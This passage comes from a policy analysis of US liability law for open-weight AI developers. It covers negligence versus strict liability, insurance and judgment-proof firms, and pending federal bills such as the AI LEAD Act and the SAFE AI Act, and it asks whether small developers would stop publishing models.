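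Weil thinks this weakness of negligence is especially serious for advanced AI. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour nobody can yet predict or prevent. In those cases a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase." Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer would invite punitive damages by arguing that it could not have reduced the danger.

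For open-weight models, the line between activity and care is even less clear. A claimant might accept that releasing the model was reasonable but argue that the developer should have kept it closed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that developers will always be able to apply stronger safety and security policies to closed models. If courts saw closed release as a reasonable precaution, negligence could discourage publishing the weights almost as much as strict liability would. The developer could answer that the benefits of publishing the weights justified the extra risk, an argument that a court can consider under negligence but not under strict liability.

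### Developers that cannot pay

A defendant is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who has no more to lose from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Such people have too little reason to avoid dangerous activities or to take care when they engage in them. The small firm in the invented example is in this position. At a 5 percent risk, it publishes because its expected loss is only $1 million, though the expected harm is $25 million.

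Shavell found that a negligence rule reduces this problem. Someone who takes enough care owes nothing under negligence even if an accident happens, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes an accident less likely. That protection can make care worth paying for even for someone with fairly few assets, but people with very few assets will be careless under either rule.

Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to AI with a hypothetical developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. Advanced measures cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5 percent, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1 percent. Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic measures are cheapest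 for it. Including its expected loss, they cost $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced measures and $205 million for the comprehensive ones.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger sets of measures, but the figures support this only for the advanced set. If a court accepted the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would adopt them, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If the court required the comprehensive measures, the developer would save money by taking only the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. The threat of damages alone would not lead it to adopt the comprehensive measures, though concern for its reputation might.

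This problem matters particularly for open weights because a small publisher can distribute a model as widely as a large one. Serving a closed model to millions of people takes a lot of computing power, which requires money or paying customers. But a five-person firm that has fine-tuned someone else's model can upload the result to a hosting site, where anyone can download it.

### Benefits that go to other people

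One objection to strict liability is that developers receive only part of their models' benefits. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a university that obtains a model's weights and fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases. If the university fine-tunes the model carelessly and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, strict liability might make the original developer pay. That risk would give developers a reason to refuse to share weights with such users, even when sharing them would help many patients.

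*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies another benefit that developers do not fully capture. When the weights are public, researchers everywhere can look for a model's faults, check its developer's safety claims and build defences, in greater number and variety than any one company's safety team. The paper also claims, too strongly, that open weights do little to help determined attackers because they can already get around the safeguards on closed models. Ramakrishnan cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which has found weaknesses in every system it has tested but also reports that defeating the best safeguards now requires longer, more sophisticated attacks.

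Suppose publishing the large firm's model would be worth $40 million to other people. With the firm's own gain of $10 million, the total benefit would be $50 million, double the expected harm of $25 million at a 5 percent risk. The firm still does not publish, because its own gain is less than its expected damages. If publication were worth only $5 million to others, it would do more harm than good, and it would be right for liability to prevent it. The firm makes the same decision in both cases because it does not count benefits to other people.

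In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes the risks of frontier AI as a negative externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who create it. Developers who do not have to pay for this harm will take too many risks, including releases whose expected harm exceeds their benefit, and liability makes them pay. An English judge argued similarly in 1880 that if the owner's reward from a dangerous machine would not cover the damage, its use was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed." But the judge counted only the owner's reward, and an open-weight developer's reward may be a small part of its model's value.

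Supporters of strict liability propose public funding to address this. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that governments should combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit other people, and Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. General funding also wouldn't change a developer's particular decisions. A well-funded company would still have reason to make its model refuse a request for code that could be misused, even if most people who asked had good intentions.

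That last point is weaker for the decision to publish weights, because a government could pay firms to publish them. In the invented example, a $3 million grant would be enough for the large firm to publish. That would be true whether publication was worth $40 million or $5 million to other people, so the government would still have to estimate the benefit. Until such grants exist, strict liability would prevent some worthwhile releases as well as harmful ones. Negligence can take public benefits into account, but Ramakrishnan acknowledges that legal costs and courts' mistakes could make it too discouraging as well.

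Neither side argues that openness should excuse carelessness. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* compares immunity for open-source developers to an old rule, since discredited by courts, that protected charities from lawsuits. People who give something away for the public good still have to take reasonable care.

### When private and public interests diverge

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a more detailed model of the public interest. In it, a developer can keep its AI model closed, give selected defenders early access before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with few restrictions. Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove the safeguards but that some casual ones will not. He also assumes that attackers and defenders who are denied the AI model will eventually find a substitute, though at different speeds.

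Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best for society in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent, closed access in 18 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 7 percent. Closed access was best in 2.5 percent of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38 percent when it was in the highest quarter. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, closed access was best in 32 percent of cases instead of 18 percent.

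In the model, a developer aims to maximize profit minus the share of the harm it has to bear, much like the formula above. Commey explains how developers could err in either direction, but does not calculate what they would choose. A developer may keep a model closed to protect its revenue, even though publishing it would help people defend themselves. Or it may publish a dangerous model to weaken a competitor, because other people will suffer most of the harm. Greater liability would correct the second mistake but could make the first one worse.

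Substitutes also make it harder to decide how much harm a developer should pay for. In Commey's baseline, a skilled attacker who cannot get the model takes about a year on average to find an adequate alternative. After three years, about 94 percent of such attackers would have one, so by then a published model would give them little they could not get elsewhere. A court that asked only whether the model had contributed to an attack might still make the developer pay for one in the fourth year.

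### Insurance, risk aversion and legal uncertainty

The formula treats a 1 percent chance of losing $250 million the same as a certain loss of $2.5 million. A risk-averse firm would pay more than $2.5 million to avoid that gamble, so it might keep a model closed even when the formula favours publishing. Such a firm would normally buy insurance, but Shavell's 1986 article shows that many would not, since part of the premium would cover damages they lack the assets to pay. Someone with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

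For the small firm in the invented example, the proportion is 92 percent. At a 5 percent risk, a fair premium for its full $250 million share would be $12.5 million, far more than the $3 million it would gain by publishing. The firm would rather go uninsured, and if insurance were compulsory, it would not publish. At a 1 percent risk, the premium would be $2.5 million, and the firm could still publish at a small profit. Compulsory insurance with accurate premiums could thus block dangerous releases and allow safer ones. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such requirements can also exclude people with few assets from activities they should be free to pursue. They also weaken the incentive to take care when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are.

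Insurers may find it difficult to set accurate premiums for open weights. An insurer could check a developer's tests before publication, but it could not see how people later changed the model or require the developer to monitor them. Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose models are hard to insure in any case because people can misuse them in so many ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers, says that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could absorb. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes using punitive damages to account for risks that nobody can insure. Developers with substantial assets would then pay more for even a moderate accident if it pointed to a much larger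 danger.

Legal uncertainty adds to these costs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* objects that, if lawmakers rely on lawsuits, judges and juries with no particular expertise in AI will set the first real safety standards for it. Some developers may ignore a risk they cannot estimate, while others may prepare for the worst. A closed developer can prepare more cheaply because it can tighten its safeguards after the first adverse ruling.

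AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that this uncertainty already puts open models at a disadvantage, partly because ideas of reasonable care come mainly from closed developers. If courts expected all developers to monitor users and close accounts as closed developers do, an open-weight developer could fail to meet that standard even after testing its model thoroughly before release.

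## What liability do open-weight developers face now, and what would pending bills add?

A developer that publishes weights in the United States already risks being sued, because ordinary tort law (the law on compensating people for wrongful harm) applies to AI companies. A new liability bill can discourage releases only by adding to that risk. In the invented example, the large firm gains $10 million by publishing and would owe $250 million if it lost in court. If it already has a 2 percent chance of losing, its expected cost is $5 million. A bill that raised the chance to 3 percent would raise the expected cost to $7.5 million, and the firm would still publish. If the chance had started at 3.5 percent, the same one-point rise would raise the expected cost from $8.75 million to $11.25 million, and the firm would not publish.

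This assumes that firms know their current liability risk, but few can, because courts have settled so little of the law. A bill may also change behaviour by drawing attention to a risk that a company had ignored. The attack on the hospital group, in which a stranger fine-tuned a published model to remove its refusals, shows how many legal questions are unsettled.

### Duty and reasonable care

The injured patient would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care. The developer would argue that it owed none, because tort law does not generally require people to protect strangers from criminals. That argument would probably fail, because the rule protects people who merely stand by, and publishing the weights is the developer's own conduct. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow, recognises a duty when someone's own conduct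 creates a risk of physical harm. It adds that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably gives another person the chance to do wrong.

Whether the developer took reasonable care would depend on what it knew and did before publishing. OpenAI's tests of harmful fine-tuning on its gpt-oss models would help the patient's case because they show that this precaution is practical. The developer could not defend itself just by pointing out that most of its competitors skip these tests. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

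Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Humanoid Liability's *AI legislation*, an anonymous online guide, lists the defences that remain, including that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the harm and that the defendant used ordinary care. AB 316 has little effect on open-weight developers, because they would usually blame a human attacker rather than the AI.

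### Causation and the attacker's crime

The patient would also have to prove that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. If they did, the developer could argue that the attack would have happened anyway because several other published models would have worked equally well. The model's marginal risk would therefore affect whether the patient could prove causation, and this defence would be much weaker for a developer whose model was far ahead of every other open one.

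In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's supreme court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy recover damages from manufacturers according to their market shares, even though the women could not identify which company had made the drug their mothers took. The ruling would be hard to apply to AI models because they differ from one another, whereas the manufacturers had all sold DES under an identical formula.

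An attacker's deliberate crime can relieve a careless developer of liability for the harm that follows. Under an older version of the Restatement, however, it does not when the likelihood of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. American courts have long disagreed about how to apply such principles to motorists who leave their keys in a car that a thief then crashes. The developer in the hospital case had trained its model to refuse hacking requests, which suggests that it foresaw hacking. It would be perverse if safety training left a developer worse off than one that had done none, and a court could avoid that result by treating the same training as evidence of care.

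### Altered models and components

Product liability law has dealt for decades with people who remove safety devices. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production process, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the machine was safe when it left the manufacturer's control and the manufacturer did not have to make its safety features impossible to get around. An open-weight developer would rely heavily on that reasoning, since removing a model's refusals is much like cutting a hole in the machine's gate.

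The comparison has limits. New York makes an exception for products purposely built to work without the safety device, and developers publish weights partly so that others can change how a model behaves. Courts in many other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration, and developers now know that people strip refusals from open models. New York's court also narrowed the defence in Liriano v. Hobart (1998), which involved a meat grinder with its guard removed. It held that a manufacturer not responsible for the altered design might still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Developers can easily publish warnings alongside a model, but warning the attacker would not have protected the patient.

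A developer might also argue that its model is a component of someone else's product. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. A company that uploads weights and has no contact with the people who download them has a good defence under the second rule, while one that helps a customer fine-tune the model has a weaker defence. Neither company is protected if a court finds that the original model was defective, for example because the developer trained it on detailed attack code without good reason.

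### Weights as products and as speech

Most of this product law applies only if weights are a product. The Restatement's basic definition covers tangible property, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who became seriously ill after relying on it. The court distinguished the ideas in a book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to produce the intended result might be more like a chart. A model that attacks computers resembles the chart more than the encyclopedia, because the harm comes from running it rather than reading it.

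The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* finds that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. Its example is Garcia v. Character Technologies, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claim proceed, but only as it concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let a claim proceed against Google as a component manufacturer, because the mother alleged that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

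Garcia is only moderately useful to the hospital patient because Character Technologies ran the chatbot on its own service, could see the conversations and could change the app at any time. The ruling also came from one trial court and decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

In the copyright case Andersen v. Stability AI, a group of artists sued over Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download. In August 2024 a federal judge in California let them pursue a claim that Stability AI had induced infringement by distributing the model. Under that theory, a developer can be liable for what other people do with published weights, but the theory rests on copyright law and on the allegation that the model contained the artists' work. The ruling is little help in predicting how a court would treat a physical injury involving a model that a stranger had altered.

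A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. Appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), one court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what code does even if the code also expresses ideas. Weights are further from ordinary speech than that program was, because programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads a model's billions of numbers for that purpose.

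Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. Licensing needs these protections more than liability does because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. Damages are awarded after publication, and a free-speech defence is less likely to defeat an award based on how a model functions.

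So the patient has an arguable claim today but faces serious obstacles on causation and alteration. The hospital group's claim for lost revenue is even weaker.

### What the AI LEAD Act would add

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley noted that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures a child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The comparison works best for a chatbot that harms a child in ordinary use. An open-weight developer would be more worried about someone modifying its model and using it to cause harm.

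The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle several of the open questions in the claimant's favour. It defines AI systems as products and covers their "sale or distribution", so a developer could be liable even if it gave its model away. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, even for personal use. The bill has no threshold for company size, computing power or cost, and no exemption for open weights, so a graduate student who published a small model would be a developer on the same terms as Meta.

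Under the bill, claimants could sue for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, even if the developer had taken "all possible care". According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes bills for conservative state legislators. Much of the bill therefore restates familiar product law, and it mainly adds certainty that this law applies to AI.

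To win a claim for careless design, a claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, so a claimant could argue that the developer should have filtered dangerous material out of the data. Because the definition does not mention how a developer distributes its model, a developer could argue that keeping the weights private is not an alternative design. That would put it in a better position than under ordinary negligence. However, the bill does not repeat the alternative design requirement when it sets out the strict liability claim, which leaves a gap in this protection.

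The rule on altered models is the most troubling part for open developers. Under the strict liability claim, a developer would not be liable for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it when the product left its control. Open-weight licences generally authorise fine-tuning, and developers can anticipate that somebody will remove a model's refusals. A licence that forbids this would not help much, since the developer could still anticipate that people would ignore it. Testing might count against a developer by proving that it knew how easily the refusals could be removed.

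The word "solely" narrows the defence further. In the hospital case, the attacker removed the refusals but did not teach the model to write software, so both the original training and the alteration contributed to the attack. New York's rule in the moulding machine case favours manufacturers more than this bill does. The bill would therefore increase a developer's exposure most in states that now follow similar rules, and less where courts already ask whether an alteration was foreseeable.

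It is unclear whether the hospital group could sue under the bill to recover its lost revenue. The bill also recognises financial and reputational injury as harm, and the heading of its main liability section mentions harm to a "business or consumer". But the section on who can go to court lists the federal Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, not companies. Read literally, that section would allow the patient to sue but not the hospital group, although the group would keep any claim it already had under state law. Congress would need to resolve this before anyone could estimate how much the bill would add to damages after a cyberattack.

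Three other provisions matter more for downloadable models than for closed ones:

- Developers could not use contracts or terms and conditions to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Common open-source licences disclaim nearly all liability, so these clauses might become unenforceable against claims under the bill.
- A claimant would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, or after they should have discovered them. The bill sets no final deadline counted from the date of release, and published weights can circulate indefinitely.
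- Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, confirm that the bill would apply to harm and conduct from before its enactment. It cannot discourage releases that have already happened, but a developer might stop distributing older models that it would otherwise have left online.

### Liability for the people who use open models

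The AI LEAD Act would also apply to "deployers", its term for people who use or operate an AI system for themselves or others. A deployer who substantially modifies a model or intentionally misuses it would be liable as a developer. The hospital's attacker fits this description, but the police never found them.

Even an honest deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer can get out of the lawsuit if the developer is present and able to pay, and the deployer has done nothing that makes it liable itself (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

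Suppose a five-person firm uses an unmodified model from a Chinese developer to help clinics calculate drug doses, and a design defect in the model injures a patient. If the patient cannot bring the Chinese developer before an American court, the firm may have to pay in its place. The firm could then try to recover the money from the developer, but it would face the same difficulty. This situation would be common because Chinese labs are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

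The bill would require foreign developers, before making a system available in the United States, to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. A developer without an agent could not lawfully deploy any AI system in the country. Having an agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but collecting a judgment from a company with no American assets would remain hard.

Small American developers could lose users for the same reason. A company choosing between a free model from a research group with no money and a paid service from a solvent corporation would have to consider who would pay if something went wrong. The bill could therefore reduce the use of open models even if every developer kept publishing them. Its supporters respond that an injured person should not go uncompensated because a firm chose a supplier that nobody can sue. According to the bill's findings, unpredictable liability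 also already hurts small businesses. But the bill's promise of clearer rules is only partly convincing, because it would let states pass stronger protections.

### The other federal proposals

All the bills discussed here are still proposals. Any that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The table compares the four most directly involved in the dispute over developer responsibility.

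| Proposal | Who would answer for harm or violations | Basis of responsibility | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of any size, and some deployers | Negligence, strict liability and broken promises | Individuals, classes, state and federal attorneys general |
| Blackburn draft | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or misuse a system | Similar claims, plus fines tied to federal evaluations | Private claimants and government |
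| CLAIM Act draft | Developers whose AI agents cause harm | Easier claims for damages | Injured third parties |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Federal safety duties, with civil penalties | Government |

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. The draft would create negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It shares much of the AI LEAD Act's approach, including its treatment of deployers who substantially modify a system, so the effect on an open developer would again depend heavily on whether routine fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification.

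Under Blackburn's draft, developers of advanced AI that failed to take part in mandatory federal evaluations could also face fines with a fixed minimum of $1 million a day. At that rate, the small firm in the invented example would lose all $20 million of its assets in 20 days. The penalty should not deter a firm that is willing to take part, but evaluations would add expense and delay to every release they covered. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for much of what their users post, two years after enactment. This could make sites that host other people's models more cautious, regardless of what the developers wanted.

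Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her CLAIM Act draft on 7 October 2026. Wu describes it as an attempt to clarify developers' liability when their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) cause harm. Its effect on open-weight developers would depend largely on whose agent a system is. The hospital's attacker might have downloaded a model and connected it to hacking tools that the model's developer had never seen. Treating that system as the developer's agent would greatly extend liability, while a rule limited to agents that a developer built or operated would not affect most open releases.

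A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy comes closer to the hospital case. It would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a wider bipartisan effort to impose such liability on the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused. Criminal liability would especially change the incentives of small developers, because a founder with no money to pay damages could still go to prison. Few publishers would have reason to worry if prosecutors had to prove that a developer intended or knowingly assisted the attack, but a law that made careless publication a crime would be a much greater deterrent.

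Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a narrower measure. Stan reports that its duty of care would concern catastrophic risks and apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. Stan names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. Such a law would not cover most open-weight developers for now, but it would cover any that caught up with those three companies.

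That measure would also override state AI laws. If it displaced ordinary tort claims too, it could reduce the liability of a developer that the hospital's patient can sue today. Blackburn's draft, by contrast, preserves general bodies of law such as the common law, the source of negligence claims.

### Would the SAFE AI Act require permission to publish?

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. They then released a discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to 2 December. The commentator Jacob Robinson says the draft would require permission to publish models and hold developers responsible for later fine-tuned versions. If he is right on both points, the bill could affect open releases more than any of the damages claims above.

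The sponsors described milder measures in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), listing safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency for frontier labs, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs added a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under an emergency power, a developer can publish unless officials intervene, whereas a permission requirement makes it wait for their approval.

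With open weights, though, the two are harder to separate. Nobody can recall published weights, so for the power to be effective, officials would have to examine an open model before its release. Maloy said that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check the work. Robinson would be right in substance if developers had to pass that check before publishing, but "permission" would be an exaggeration if they only had to undergo it and disclose the result.

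His claim about fine-tuned versions could also mean two things. A developer might have to test, before release, what other people could do by altering its model, as SB 1047 would have required. Testing would be a substantial cost, but one the developer could estimate, and the work would end. Or the developer might violate the law whenever somebody else's altered version proved dangerous, which would leave it exposed for as long as copies existed. The November announcement does not mention fine-tuned versions, so it neither supports nor refutes this part of his reading. It mentions civil penalties but not compensation, which suggests that "answering for" an altered model would mean facing a regulator more than paying victims.

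The wording may still change, as Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking comments from experts and working with the relevant committees. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stricter rules. A developer that satisfied the federal law might still face the patient's lawsuit in state court.

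## Would small developers stop releasing models?

A liability law could make small developers liable for the models they publish, depending on whom it covers. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on nearly all small developers, whereas the AI LEAD Act, which has no size threshold, would apply to anyone who publishes weights. Even a law that exempts small developers could affect them by leading large companies to stop publishing the models that small developers adapt.

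### Who trains small open models, and at what cost

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained a model with 32 billion weights on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in about 56 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $2.75 million, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). A Swiss public project used about 6 million chip-hours to train a model with 70 billion weights, according to *Apertus* (2025), and about 2 million more to update it, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the cost of a smaller European model at about €500,000. Arcee AI, a start-up in San Francisco, had $30 million in the bank when it decided to train its own models. The company's whole 2025 range cost about $20 million, including salaries, as Dina (2026) reports in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*.

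| Model | Reported cost | Training computation | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | €500,000 | 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.06% |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | $20 million for the whole 2025 range | About 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2) | $2.75 million | Below 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Under 5% |
| Apertus 70B | About 6 million chip-hours | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.7% |

Two of the computation figures are estimates. The Trinity Large figure comes from applying a common rule of thumb, six operations per active weight for each token of training text, to the 13 billion active weights and 17 trillion tokens reported in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The Olmo 3 figure is an upper limit that assumes every chip ran at full speed for all 56 days.

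All four models are far below the usual thresholds for regulation. SB 1047 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about 15 times what the Apertus team used. SB 1047 also required that the computing cost more than $100 million, and the California Act places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

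The cost of a final training run leaves out experiments and data preparation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts about 13.2 million chip-hours for the whole Olmo 3 series, nine times the total for the final runs. At $2 per chip-hour, the series would cost about $26 million, still only about a quarter of SB 1047's cost threshold.

Some start-ups are not small in this sense. Reflection AI, founded in 2024, released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports a valuation of $25 billion and two computing deals worth a combined $7.3 billion. The company could easily spend enough on one model to have come under SB 1047, although a law with a revenue threshold might exempt it. Arcee is further from SB 1047's spending threshold. It reportedly raised at least $150 million in September 2026. If it spent 65 to 70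 percent of that, as it did with its earlier capital, the total would be about $100 million, spread across salaries, data and several models.

A developer exempt from frontier laws can still have duties under other laws. The EngGPT2 team says its half-million-euro model counts as a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, although the Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models.

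### If large companies stopped publishing

In 2024, the main fear among opponents of SB 1047 was that companies like Meta would close their models, Bloomberg Law reported. Many start-ups then depended on Meta's Llama models, which had more than 300 million downloads. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year, according to Local News Matters.

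Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models overtook American ones anyway. Forlini describes China as dominating open models by October 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Nvidia's Nemotron was then the most-used American open model, in sixth place, and OpenAI's gpt-oss was 19th. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that Chinese developers built seven of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August. Stoica may still have been right that the bill would have hurt American developers.

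If liability led Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI to stop publishing weights, many small firms could keep building on Chinese models, whose developers American courts would find harder to reach. Firms that sell to governments or other customers unwilling to use Chinese models would lose more. They have some alternatives for now. Several Western companies released open models within a single week in October (Capelouto, 2026, *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear*).

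Replacing a lost base model can be expensive. Arcee, which used to adapt other developers' models, committed most of its capital to training its own. A five-person firm could not afford that. It could build on Ai2's or the Swiss project's models, which frontier bills would not affect, but it would probably have to accept weaker performance. Even Reflection, which has far more money than Ai2 or the Swiss project, compared Beam with a Chinese model that was three months old and already had a successor.

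### Has legal risk stopped a release?

There appears to be no documented case in which a small developer cancelled, delayed or restricted a release of weights because it feared liability for misuse. Small developers have often expressed the fear, however. More than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator signed a letter warning that SB 1047's "vague language" could "kill California tech". Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, asked how a developer could prove that its forecast of a general-purpose model's risks would match the view of an unknown judge and jury ten years later. He was objecting to a statement under penalty of perjury, which legislators later removed. The founders made these arguments while the bill was still under negotiation, and they gave up nothing by making them.

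The closest documented cases concern training data and copyright. EleutherAI, a small non-profit research group, published the Pile, a large collection of text that included more than 180,000 works known as Books3. Books3 disappeared from the internet in August 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group sent a legal notice, according to VentureBeat's *One of the world’s largest AI training datasets*. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* adds that the Pile also went offline under pressure from rightsholders.

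EleutherAI kept publishing. It spent two years with partners assembling a replacement dataset from openly licensed and public-domain text, and released it with two models trained on it. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* says that researchers at some companies blamed lawsuits for preventing them from releasing work on data, while Ai2, Hugging Face and two smaller organisations continued to disclose their data. It argues that the lawsuits barely changed which data developers used, but greatly reduced what they disclosed.

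If developers were liable for misuse, they might likewise keep publishing weights but say less about tests that found dangerous abilities. However, a small developer has more reason to expect a copyright claim than a misuse claim, because an author can search a published dataset for their book, while an attack may be hard to trace to a model.

Civitai hosts open-weight image models that people share, but does not develop them. In July 2025 it blocked visitors from the United Kingdom because of the Online Safety Act. In a notice copied into the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, the company said a team of its size could not manage the law's age checks, risk assessments and personal liability for staff. The block cut British users off from lawful models as well as harmful ones.

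Civitai also banned models made to imitate real people, citing payment companies and new rules in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that people had repeatedly used the site to make sexual images of others without their consent. Given this misuse, few people would call the loss of those models a chilling effect.

Small developers more often complain about money. 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, as saying that almost every leading venture capital firm turned the company down. The summary attributes this to limited investor interest and does not mention liability, though legal risk might be part of the reason investors avoid open models.

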